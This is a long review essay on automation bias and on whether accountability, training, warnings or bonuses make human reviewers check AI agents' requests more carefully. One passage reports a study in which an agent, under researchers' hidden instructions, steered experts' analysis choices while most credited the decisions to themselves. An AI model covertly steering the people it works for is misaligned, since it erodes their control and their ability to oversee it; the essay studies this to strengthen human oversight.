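Another of Skitka's experiments nearly includes one of the missing groups. In it, 144 students did the flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, after one of three kinds of training. In the ordinary training, students learned that they *could* check the aid's directions against the map and gauges. In a stricter version, they learned that they *must* check every direction. The third version also required checking, but students first learned that people rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of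 the students in each condition also saw the word "Verify" beside every direction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the training that explained the errors significantly reduced commission errors. The "Verify" prompt made no significant difference, and nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports the same pattern.

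The students who had to verify every direction had a very specific goal but were not told to expect an interview or any other accounting. If a goal were sufficient, they should have followed clearly fewer wrong directions, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against the goal-setting objection. Each kind of training had 32 crews or solo students, and their scores varied widely, so a true benefit as large as that of the third training could have shown up as the half-error difference between the first two rows. The comparison also spans two experiments, and the 2000 accountability study may have differed in other ways.

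Training probably helped only with commission errors because a wrong direction gives people something to check. The screen shows which button to press, and a student who remembers the warning can look at the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so the student has to keep watching the gauges. A permission request is more like the first case. But a reviewer who relies on an AI system to highlight the risky parts of a long change also faces the second problem, because the danger may be in a part the system didn't highlight.

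### A second pair of eyes

The pairs in the same experiment made as many errors as the students working alone. Both members were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" could press the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test a second reviewer who could focus on monitoring. Many workplaces are fairly similar, though, because the second person to approve a change has their own job to do. A related simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

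Sharing a duty can make each person do less of it. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A second approval may therefore add little checking if each reviewer assumes the other has read the request and neither expects to explain what they did.

Skitka also tested whether people who make commission errors have looked at the gauges and decided to trust the aid anyway. In three more experiments, participants read scenarios about a plane, a car or a nuclear plant in which a computer and the gauges disagreed. The scenarios showed both readings side by side and stated how reliable each source was. Participants showed no general preference for the computer.

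This suggests that people in the flight task mostly went wrong because they hadn't checked the gauges. In the terms used for human gates, their verification effort was too low, and their blocking threshold was less of a problem. This is fairly encouraging for accountability, because it would be easier to get people to check more often than to talk them out of a belief that computers know best. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and nobody had to read the gauges while steering.

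Participants in the car and nuclear scenarios did have a different bias, towards taking action. In the nuclear scenario, they tended to side with whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor, especially if the alternative risked releasing radioactivity. It isn't obvious how this applies to someone reviewing an AI agent's requests, because approving a request lets the agent act, but the reviewer may also think of blocking it as the decisive action.

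### Later experiments

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among accountable students.

This result is roughly what we would expect from the checking inequality. Accountability raises the reviewer's own loss from a missed fault (L), and that increase matters more when the fault rate (p) is high. It adds twice as much to the value of a check when an aid is wrong 40% of the time as when it is wrong 20% of the time. By the same logic, the result is less relevant to AI agents that are nearly always right. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the same increase in L would add only one eightieth as much to the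 value of a check as it would at 40%.

Errors were frequent in the other laboratory tasks too. In the version of Skitka's task with 80 students, the automated aid failed on 12 of 100 events. If accountability works by making people care more about faults they already expect, these experiments probably overstate its effect on real reviews, where faults are presumably rarer. However, a real reviewer may have much more to lose than a student, which would make the effect larger.

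*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, tested whether accountability works without an authority figure nearby. In the study, 40 students played a hospital scheduling game with an automated partner. Each side ran its own hospital and scored a point for every patient treated. Players could lend the partner doctors, nurses and surgeons, and the partner tended to share as much as they did.

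Half of the students read that an expert would interview them afterwards and that they would have to justify their strategies. The others heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped the computer from collecting data, and an unplugged drive lay beside it to make the story believable.

The students who expected an interview shared 13.9 resources on average, compared with 9.25 in the other group. Their partner's score was higher (58.0 versus 53.2), but their own was lower (79.6 versus 82.6). The combined score did not differ significantly (137.6 with accountability and 135.8 without it). They didn't report putting in more effort either.

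Accountability clearly changed what these students did, mostly by leading them to move points from one hospital to the other. They may have shared more because generosity would be easy to defend in an interview. The game contained no wrong advice for them to catch, so it can't show that accountability reduces automation bias. It suggests that people will put effort into whatever they expect to look good, which fits the results for the speed and tracking groups in the 2000 experiment.

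Some of the difference may also have come from indifference in the comparison group, since students who believe that nobody is recording anything have unusually little reason to try. Few workplaces tell reviewers that their decisions are not recorded.

### Responsible for a hiring decision

The test most similar to a modern human check on AI gave a less encouraging result. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, used a dashboard to choose applicants for two jobs, one after the other. For each job, the dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to pick the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

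One group received basic instructions. A second read that similar systems made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | Correct choices out of 5, first and second job |
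|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 15.2 | 4.10 and 4.46 |
| Warned about errors | 15.2 | 32.2 | 4.39 and 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5 | 17.8 | 4.16 and 4.19 |

The warned group checked significantly more than the basic group on a few measures, including the two in the table, but the responsible group did not. Neither group made significantly better choices, but the basic group already got more than four out of five right, so there was little room for improvement. People who opened more pages tended to choose better.

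Participants in the responsible group were more likely to agree that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the basic group. But the software's record of what they opened shows no significant increase in checking. An organisation that surveyed its reviewers after reminding them of their responsibility might get similarly favourable answers even if their checking had not increased.

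Kupfer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the instructions stressed responsibility for the decision, whereas earlier research had found that people perform better when they answer for how they decide than when they answer for the result. This only partly fits the study, because participants were also told to expect questions about their reasoning. The second is that people in any experiment already expect to be evaluated, so a formal announcement adds little. Skitka's group had run into the same problem. If the second explanation is right, laboratory studies may underestimate what accountability would do for a reviewer who currently expects no questions.

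The sample was also small. For the first job, the responsible group opened 2.15 more detail pages than the basic group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more. The true effect could be zero or close to a doubling, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of responsibility. It suggests that reading a paragraph about legal duties once can't be relied on to make people check.

The evidence for the warning isn't especially strong either. The warning made a significant difference on only four of the 18 measures of checking, and three of those measured time, clicks and page visits for the same interview transcripts. Only the warned group's instructions said that artificial intelligence had evaluated the applicants, and that alone could have made them more suspicious.

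Still, other experiments also support telling people how a system fails. Skitka's training on the two kinds of error reduced commission errors, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases in experiments set in a medical context. A warning raises the reviewer's estimate of p, while accountability raises L. An organisation could do both, and because p and L are multiplied in the inequality, each measure should make the other more effective. None of these experiments tested that combination.

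### Few tests with current AI systems

Very few published experiments compare people who are made answerable for how they use a current AI system with people who aren't. The hiring study used a mock-up dashboard with errors that the researchers had written into it. Anthropic's coding study had no group that expected to explain its approvals.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) registers an ongoing trial of how trust in an AI forecasting tool and accountability for its errors affect people's reliance on its advice. The trial began in October 2025 and should end in December 2027. Its results could show whether people who must answer for an AI system's mistakes rely on it less. But forecasting differs from reviewing an agent's actions, where the person sees a stream of requests and usually has no forecast of their own to fall back on.

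The missing experiment would be simple to add to a set-up like Anthropic's. One group of testers would approve commands as before. A second group would know that someone would ask at the end what they had looked at for a few of their approvals. A third would expect questions about how quickly they had worked. A fourth would be told to prioritise careful checking but wouldn't have to explain anything, which would finally test the goal-setting objection. Each tester would see a dangerous command at a random point in the session. The researchers would also need to count refusals of safe commands, because testers who expect to be questioned could refuse more commands of every kind.

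### An hour is too short to measure drift

The 80 students in Skitka's experiment spent a little over an hour on the flight task. Wilkins's main game lasted 16 minutes, and the hiring tasks took at most 20 minutes in total. Sessions this short can show how much automation bias people have that day and whether accountability changes it, but not whether accountability slows reviewer drift over months. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long accountability's effects last.

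The effects of accountability might not last long if nobody ever asks reviewers to explain their decisions. Participants in the hiring study expected to justify their choices but never had to, and the researchers told them so at the end. This works only once, with people who won't return. After a few weeks, a reviewer at a company would notice that nobody had asked about any of their approvals and would come to think being asked was less likely, just as they lower their estimate of the fault rate after a run of uneventful approvals. Accountability that exists only in a policy document could therefore weaken over time, as checking does.

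Real questions might have the opposite effect. A reviewer who regularly has to explain what they examined could get into the habit of examining it, and might keep doing so when tired. They could also learn a stock answer that satisfies the person asking. The laboratory studies don't indicate which is more likely.

Testing whether accountability slows the decline in reviewers' care would require following the same reviewers for months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that assign whole clusters of decision-makers to a condition from trials that assign each decision separately. Assigning each decision separately would work badly here, because a reviewer who has to explain a random half of their approvals may start reading all of them more carefully, which would hide the effect. Teammates who share an office would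 also hear about the interviews in which others explain their approvals. It would be better to assign whole teams and give every team the same harmless test items with known faults, in the first weeks and again several months later. If accountability slows the decline, the teams that have to explain their approvals should lose less of their catch rate between the two tests, even if they were no better at the start.

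## What kinds of accountability improve judgment, and which make it worse?

Most experiments on accountability involve no automated aid. Psychologists ask people to judge a defendant, a student or a job candidate, tell some of them they will have to justify their judgment, and compare the groups. The results are mixed. Hall (2015) notes that accountability can weaken or strengthen cognitive biases, and lists studies linking it to age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

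In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments to find when accountability leads to careful, self-critical thought. They found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps when the audience cares about accuracy, knows the subject reasonably well, has a legitimate reason to ask, and asks how people reached their judgment instead of how it turned out. Few approval queues are likely to meet all these conditions.

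### When the reviewer knows what the manager wants

When people must defend a judgement to someone whose opinion they don't know, they can't predict the objections, so they look for objections themselves. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, summarise the early evidence for it. When judging a legal case, accountable people remembered more of the evidence and, unlike others, did not give extra weight to what they read first. When predicting how other people had answered a personality test, they were more accurate and their confidence was more realistic.

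People who know their audience's opinion can adopt it. Tetlock's theory, as Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes it, assumes that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Agreeing with them is an easy way to do that because it requires no study of the evidence. Politicians have to work to find out what their audience thinks, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that they routinely spend significant amounts of time with pollsters. A reviewer whose manager complains whenever a request has waited ten minutes already knows that the manager wants quick decisions.

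Even if this manager also sincerely tells reviewers that they are accountable for safe approvals, the reviewers still know that they will have to defend a block and usually won't have to defend an approval. They may raise their threshold for blocking just to avoid having to defend the decision. Making them answer to the same manager more often would probably make this worse. If reviewers know that the security team prefers blocks, having them answer to that team might only reverse the bias.

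*Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff at several advertising agencies, shows how people who expect to justify their judgements shift towards what their own audience favours. Participants gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, saw research data, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Expecting to justify their predictions led account and research staff, whose supervisors tended to favour numbers, to rely more on the research. It led creative staff, whose department valued empathy and personal judgement, to rely on the research less. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

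If the same thing happens when people review AI actions, asking a product manager and a security engineer to justify their decisions could make them disagree more and make each surer of being right.

### When the decision has already been made

Timing matters because people who learn that they must explain a position only after committing to it put most of their effort into defending it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. A manager who first asks about an approval after something has gone wrong should therefore expect a defence of the approval. The defence may be thorough, but the thinking comes too late to affect the decision.

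Past approvals can also commit a reviewer before a new request arrives. Someone who has approved forty deletions without reading them can't easily call the forty-first dangerous without raising doubts about the others. If a company introduces accountability after standards have slipped for a year, some reviewers may defend the lax standard they have been using. The experiments did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to start asking reviewers about their decisions in their first weeks.

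The other conditions concern who is asking. Reviewers who think that an auditor has no business questioning them, or is looking for someone to blame, have a reason to say as little as possible. If the auditor knows nothing about the work, a fluent answer is enough, so reviewers have little reason to prepare for hard questions. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) adds other choices that an employer of intelligence analysts would face, such as whether the audience is of equal or higher status, collaborative or adversarial, tolerant or intolerant of dissent, and moderate or extreme in its reaction to failure. These choices can be combined in too many ways for anyone to look up the right combination for an approval queue.

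### Thinking harder about the wrong things

Even pre-emptive self-criticism can make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants learned only how many hours he studied. Others also learned details such as that he played tennis a few times a month or that his friends thought him honest. At least 80% of people in a preliminary test had judged each extra detail useless for the prediction.

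Useless details tend to pull predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In an experiment with students, accountability made this effect stronger. The accountable students also responded more to additional relevant details, so they weren't just avoiding extreme answers that might be hard to defend. They used more of the information but were no better at telling which parts mattered. The experiment had only ten students in each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

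AI agents often supply a lot of detail with a request. For example, an agent asking to delete branches might explain that the names match the usual pattern, the tests pass and the user asked for a tidy-up. The important fact is that the branches are on the shared server. A conscientious reviewer who considers every sentence could give that fact too little weight, while a less diligent one who looks only at the command might notice it.

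Experience may help with this. In the advertising experiment, accountable staff who received uninformative research relied more on their own judgement, so they apparently noticed that the research was of little use.

### Process or outcome?

Lerner and Tetlock's preference for questions about process is based on experiments such as one by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996), in which people judged the attitudes of others. Holding people accountable for outcomes made their judgements noisier, meaning that they varied more in ways unrelated to the right answer. A reviewer with noisy judgement might block a command on Monday and approve the same command on Tuesday. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared this kind of accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants to hit the ball and learns nothing about how to do it.

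The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) found that it led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each piece of evidence contributed separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. An AI's commands often have to be judged in the second way, since the harm from deleting a folder depends on whether there is a copy elsewhere. Janina Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds of task and found that, in both, having to justify randomly chosen judgements didn't change people's accuracy or the way they seemed to arrive at their answers.

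All of these were short laboratory studies. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 people through a forecasting tournament that ran for nearly ten months from August 2014. Participants gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

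All the forecasters took the same 90-minute training course, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. Outcome-accountable forecasters received scores for accuracy alone. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of this score came from behaviour that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained raters, about 11 per explanation on average, who judged how useful each forecaster's explanation was and how well it applied the training. A hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

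Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to the correct one of two options scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The table shows the score for each group's average forecast, and the probability a forecaster would have to give the correct option on every two-option question to get that score.

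| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate group forecasts, and its lead over process accountability grew during the season. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate at first and diverged later, which a one-hour experiment would have missed. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for process stick to the approved method because it gives them an excuse if they turn out to be wrong, while people who answer for results are freer to find out what works.

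Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. Forecasters who were accountable for their process wrote explanations that more often persuaded the raters to change their own forecasts, and 85% of updates across all groups were improvements. But updates improved forecasts by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation, so the process-accountable forecasters were more persuasive without giving better advice.

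The comparison has some problems. Among people working alone, 22% of process-accountable forecasters dropped out, compared with 14% of outcome-accountable ones, so the groups may have become less alike. Chang and colleagues also concede that a different process score might have worked better. A separate group with no accountability did much worse (0.411), but the researchers had not matched it to the others. Its members also received no feedback, which could explain much of the gap.

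Outcome accountability may not work as well at a human gate, mainly because reviewers hear about few of their mistakes. The forecasters learned the right answer to every question, and the outcome-accountable ones received new scores about three times a month. With the fault rate of 0.5% used earlier, 2,000 actions would contain about ten faults. If reviewers hear about one in ten of the faults they miss, someone who reads nothing and misses all ten still has a 35% chance of a clean record. A careful reviewer who catches eight has an 81% chance, so about one in five careful reviewers would have a missed fault on their record. A manager who looked only at outcomes would often praise careless reviewers.

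The case for process accountability is therefore stronger at a human gate than in the tournament, at least until the organisation has a better way of finding missed faults. Chang and colleagues think process accountability may work best where standard practice reliably leads to good results, but they add that such work is also the easiest to hand to an algorithm. If a reviewer only has to follow a short checklist, an automated check could probably follow it more consistently.

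### Reasons that leave out the agent

Process accountability depends on people's explanations at least partly reflecting how they decided. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, provides some of the most direct evidence on this for current AI agents. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to use Anthropic's coding agent to analyse data on a fictional cooperative's advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or stop it.

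The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, the agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for whichever option a coin flip had selected. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they had already favoured the other option, they switched 60% of the time.

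The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The prediction analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

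Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents its study as a test of the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. The result is strong evidence against that assumption, but it doesn't mean that the participants were careless or dishonest. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error, and the 86% can't be compared with the rate at which people approve dangerous commands. An analyst who has to explain a choice of measure will naturally argue for it, and may sincerely believe the argument even if they first heard it from the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

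KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the study, gives other reasons for caution. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had begun. The hidden instructions made the agent argue for one side, which it may have done more strongly than an agent usually would. However, an agent without these instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so an ordinary agent can also be consistent in its choices.

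Even before there were AI agents, people left out influences when they explained their decisions. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which altered prices on property listings swayed estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement. Experience seems to have given them better explanations without making them harder to influence. Similarly, pilots in Mosier and Skitka's work "remembered" cues that were not there.

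If a reviewer must write a sentence explaining each approval, and the agent has already supplied one such as "these branches are no longer in use", the reviewer can copy it in a few seconds. The record will look the same whether or not they checked that it was true. A written reason is good evidence of checking only if someone who hadn't checked would struggle to write it. Otherwise, requiring reasons adds a little work to every approval and barely changes how much the reviewer can expect to lose by missing a fault.

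Asking reviewers to explain their decisions on a detailed form instead of in a blank box may not help much. *The Promise of Accountability*, a UC Berkeley dissertation, tested whether accountability reduces racial bias in judgements about criminal suspects. In two of its three experiments, some participants gave reasons in response to a general prompt, while others answered specific questions, like those on a standard form, about their criteria and how they had weighed them. Neither version clearly reduced bias. The test was limited, because in one of these experiments the participants who were not held accountable tended to be harsher on the White suspect, so they did not show the bias that the form was meant to correct.

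The content of the questions probably matters more than their number. A reviewer can answer "Why did you approve this?" by repeating the agent's explanation. But to answer "Which of these branches contained work that wasn't saved elsewhere?", the reviewer must have looked, unless the agent's message already contains the answer.

It also matters whether the reviewer or the agent gives a view first. In the study of analysts, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one in 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the expert's view first. This is harder at a human gate, where the agent always goes first because its request is a proposal. An organisation could still hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer has written down what they think the command will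 do. That would be far too slow for every file edit, but it might be worth the extra minute before a deletion on a shared server.

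## Do bonuses for accuracy or independent checking reduce overreliance?

A reviewer has to spend extra time to check a risky approval carefully, and an organisation could pay them for it. In the checking inequality, a bonus for correct decisions raises L, the reviewer's own loss from missing a fault, while a bonus for working without the AI offsets c, the effort of checking. Researchers have tested both bonuses on people recruited online, with mixed results.

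### Paying people to work alone

Holstein and colleagues designed their bonus to cancel the effort term that makes overreliance rational in their model. To test it, they gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence. They could accept the answer or choose a category themselves on a second screen that didn't show the AI's answer. People and the AI were about equally good at ten of the images, the AI was better at another ten, and people were better at the rest.

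Each of three groups of 60 worked under a different payment scheme, and the maximum payout was £1.80 in all three. In the targeted scheme, the bonus applied only to the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| Scheme | Pay per correct answer | Bonus for a correct answer chosen alone | AI answers accepted | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
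| Bonus everywhere | 3p | 3p | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, on half the images | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses led people to accept far fewer of the AI's answers, but accuracy rose slightly with the targeted bonus and fell slightly with the bonus that applied everywhere. The gap was wider on the ten images that people were better at, where accuracy was 57.3% with the targeted bonus, 48.2% with the bonus that applied everywhere and 49.9% with no bonus.

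Targeting could matter because a bonus on every image rewards participants for copying the AI's answer. Suppose the AI has an 87.5% chance of being right about an image. With the bonus on every image, accepting the AI's answer earns 2.6p on average. Clicking through to the second screen and entering the same answer earns 5.2p, and the participant doesn't have to look at the photograph. With the targeted bonus, this image carries no extra pay, so copying the answer earns no more than accepting it.

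If the AI's answer has only a 37.5% chance of being right, the targeted bonus applies. Copying the answer then earns 3.4p on average (9p × 0.375), while someone who would be right half the time without the AI can earn 4.5p on average by working it out. The targeted scheme pays for independent work mainly when the AI's answer isn't worth copying.

Participants noticed the loophole, and some said openly that they used it for the money. They chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time when the bonus applied everywhere, compared with 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. These figures overstate the copying because they include people who looked at the photograph and honestly agreed with the AI.

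The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is much weaker than the evidence that it reduced reliance. The overall gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary comparison would give a t-statistic of about 0.5, far below the roughly 2 needed for significance, but Holstein and colleagues report 5.04. Their analysis gave more weight to people with more precise results, and it seems to have treated those weights as extra participants. In an ordinary comparison, the larger gain on images that people were better at would have a t-statistic of roughly 1.4, also too low for significance, but the drop in reliance would still be easily significant.

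Holstein and colleagues also argue that the targeted bonus directed effort to the right images rather than just making people try harder in general, because accuracy improved significantly only on images with the bonus. But the gains were nearly the same, at 1.3 points on images with the bonus and 1.0 on those without.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their reported mental load. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with this bonus, compared with 16.3 for the group with no bonus. That trade might be acceptable when a person must approve AI actions before they take effect, because an unreviewed action can wait, while a wrongly approved one goes ahead.

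More seriously, the targeted bonus gives people no reason to check answers the AI is confident about. If an agent were wrongly confident that the branches on a shared server were no longer in use, the reviewer would earn nothing extra for catching the mistake.

### Paying for right answers

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that people accepted an AI's wrong answers less often when they were paid more for correct ones. They asked 114 people to work out which of four exits led out of each of 16 large mazes. An AI suggested an exit for each maze and was wrong on four of them. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. A correct answer earned one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

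The estimated effect is 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. If this is on a log-odds scale, as seems likely, someone who accepted half of the AI's wrong answers at one cent a maze would accept about 28% of them at 50 cents. Everyone worked at both rates, which may have exaggerated the difference, since a person who has just been earning 50 cents a maze may make little effort for one cent.

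Highlighting the route had a much larger effect (2.47, apparently on the same scale) than multiplying the pay by fifty. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line. In another experiment in the paper, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Written directions such as "left, left, up" worked no better than no explanation, probably because following them took so much work.

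These explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers made sure that the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible error. An agent's explanation for deleting a branch may contain no visible error even when the deletion is a mistake.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an accuracy bonus on a task closer to real oversight. Online workers judged whether sentences written by the company's chatbot were accurate. Some worked alone, some saw search results and quotations that an AI fact-checker had selected, and others also saw its reasoning and verdicts. Workers in the bonus groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

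The results below are for the 280 sentences the AI was least certain about. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and the bonus didn't reduce overreliance. Even when both groups could earn the bonus, workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on sentences the AI had got wrong than workers who worked alone. The one encouraging result was that people working alone improved on these sentences from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this only just reached significance and was one of several comparisons.

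The bonus was probably big enough to matter. Over 15 ratings, roughly an hour's work, someone who is right 68% of the time has a 24% chance of reaching the target. Raising their accuracy to 73% would increase that chance to 39%. Workers with the bonus also seem to have spent longer on each sentence, which suggests they tried harder, but the extra effort didn't make them much more accurate.

As with the mazes, changing what people saw helped more than paying them. Without a bonus, the search results and quotations raised accuracy by six points, while the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone by 1.6 points. But in a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, people working alone got 74.1% of these sentences right, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference.

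### Can more effort find the answer?

The three experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain their results.

| Experiment | Change in pay | What checking involves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues: distorted photographs | Same maximum, with part reserved for working alone | Looking for a few seconds, sometimes without ever being sure | Much less reliance, little or no gain in accuracy |
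| Vasconcelos and colleagues: large mazes | 50 cents per correct answer instead of one | Tracing a path, which is slow but settles the question | Less overreliance |
| Jain and colleagues: factual sentences | Double hourly pay for 80% accuracy | Searching for sources, which may be unclear or disagree | No clear change in accuracy or overreliance |

The mazes had the largest proportional increase in pay, which may be enough to explain why the bonus worked there. But they were also the only task in which effort reliably led to the right answer, because anyone patient enough to trace the path would know whether the AI was wrong. Looking longer at a badly distorted photograph may not help a person recognise it, and a fact-checker who reads three more web pages may still have the same doubts.

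If the AI has supplied an argument, reviewers may even spend the extra time reading it more carefully and become convinced by it. That would explain why the bonus didn't reduce the fact-checkers' overreliance on the AI's verdicts, although Jain and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Reviewing an agent's actions involves both easy and difficult checks. Listing the branches that a command would delete takes a few seconds and gives a definite answer, so a reward for doing it could work well. It is much harder to judge whether a 2,000-line code change has a subtle security flaw, and a bonus won't help a reviewer who lacks the skill to find it.

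Reviewers may also have to fix the faults they find. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, people reportedly corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction required extra work. Huang and colleagues' model predicts this for reviewers who have to redo whatever they reject. A bonus would have to compensate reviewers for fixing problems as well as looking for them. It might be cheaper to let reviewers block an action with one click and send the repair to someone else.

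### Less effort when the AI is confident

Even people paid for accuracy check less when an AI gives a high-confidence estimate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, based on material from Wikipedia. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and greater accuracy also improved their chance of winning $20. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

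This is partly sensible, because the researchers had adjusted the AI's estimates to match how often such statements were true, and had told participants so. Someone who trusted a 95% estimate had little reason to spend a minute searching. Everyone received the accuracy payments, so we can't tell from the experiment how much less people would have checked without them.

However, participants didn't save effort by accepting the AI's confident answers. They would have been right more often if they had followed the AI every time it put the probability that a statement was true above 69% or below 33%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting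 distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

A bonus for working alone would probably have made these people less accurate, because they were already giving their own judgement too much weight. Similarly, with the photographs, offering the bonus on every image cut acceptance of the AI's answers from 73.4% to 29.7% on the ten images that the AI was better at. Accuracy on these images didn't fall, perhaps because so many people copied the AI's answer anyway. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its reviewers rely on the AI too much or too little before it pays them to be more independent.

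The drop in effort did only modest harm. In a second experiment, showing people the AI's estimate instead of hiding it shortened the average judgement by 3.7 seconds, from about 48 seconds. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the quality of people's own information hardly changed overall. But for statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, people's chance of being right from their own information alone fell by 2.7 percentage points.

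Human effort adds less when the AI is better. The experiments used GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the statements by itself. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated the benefit of human checking with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it was right 86.4% of the time, and sending people the 13.9% of statements it was least sure about would raise this only to 86.7%. That is a small gain for the effort if all mistakes are equally harmful. But when people review an AI's actions before they happen, wrongly approving a single deletion may do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary delays.

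### A bonus for faults that hardly ever come

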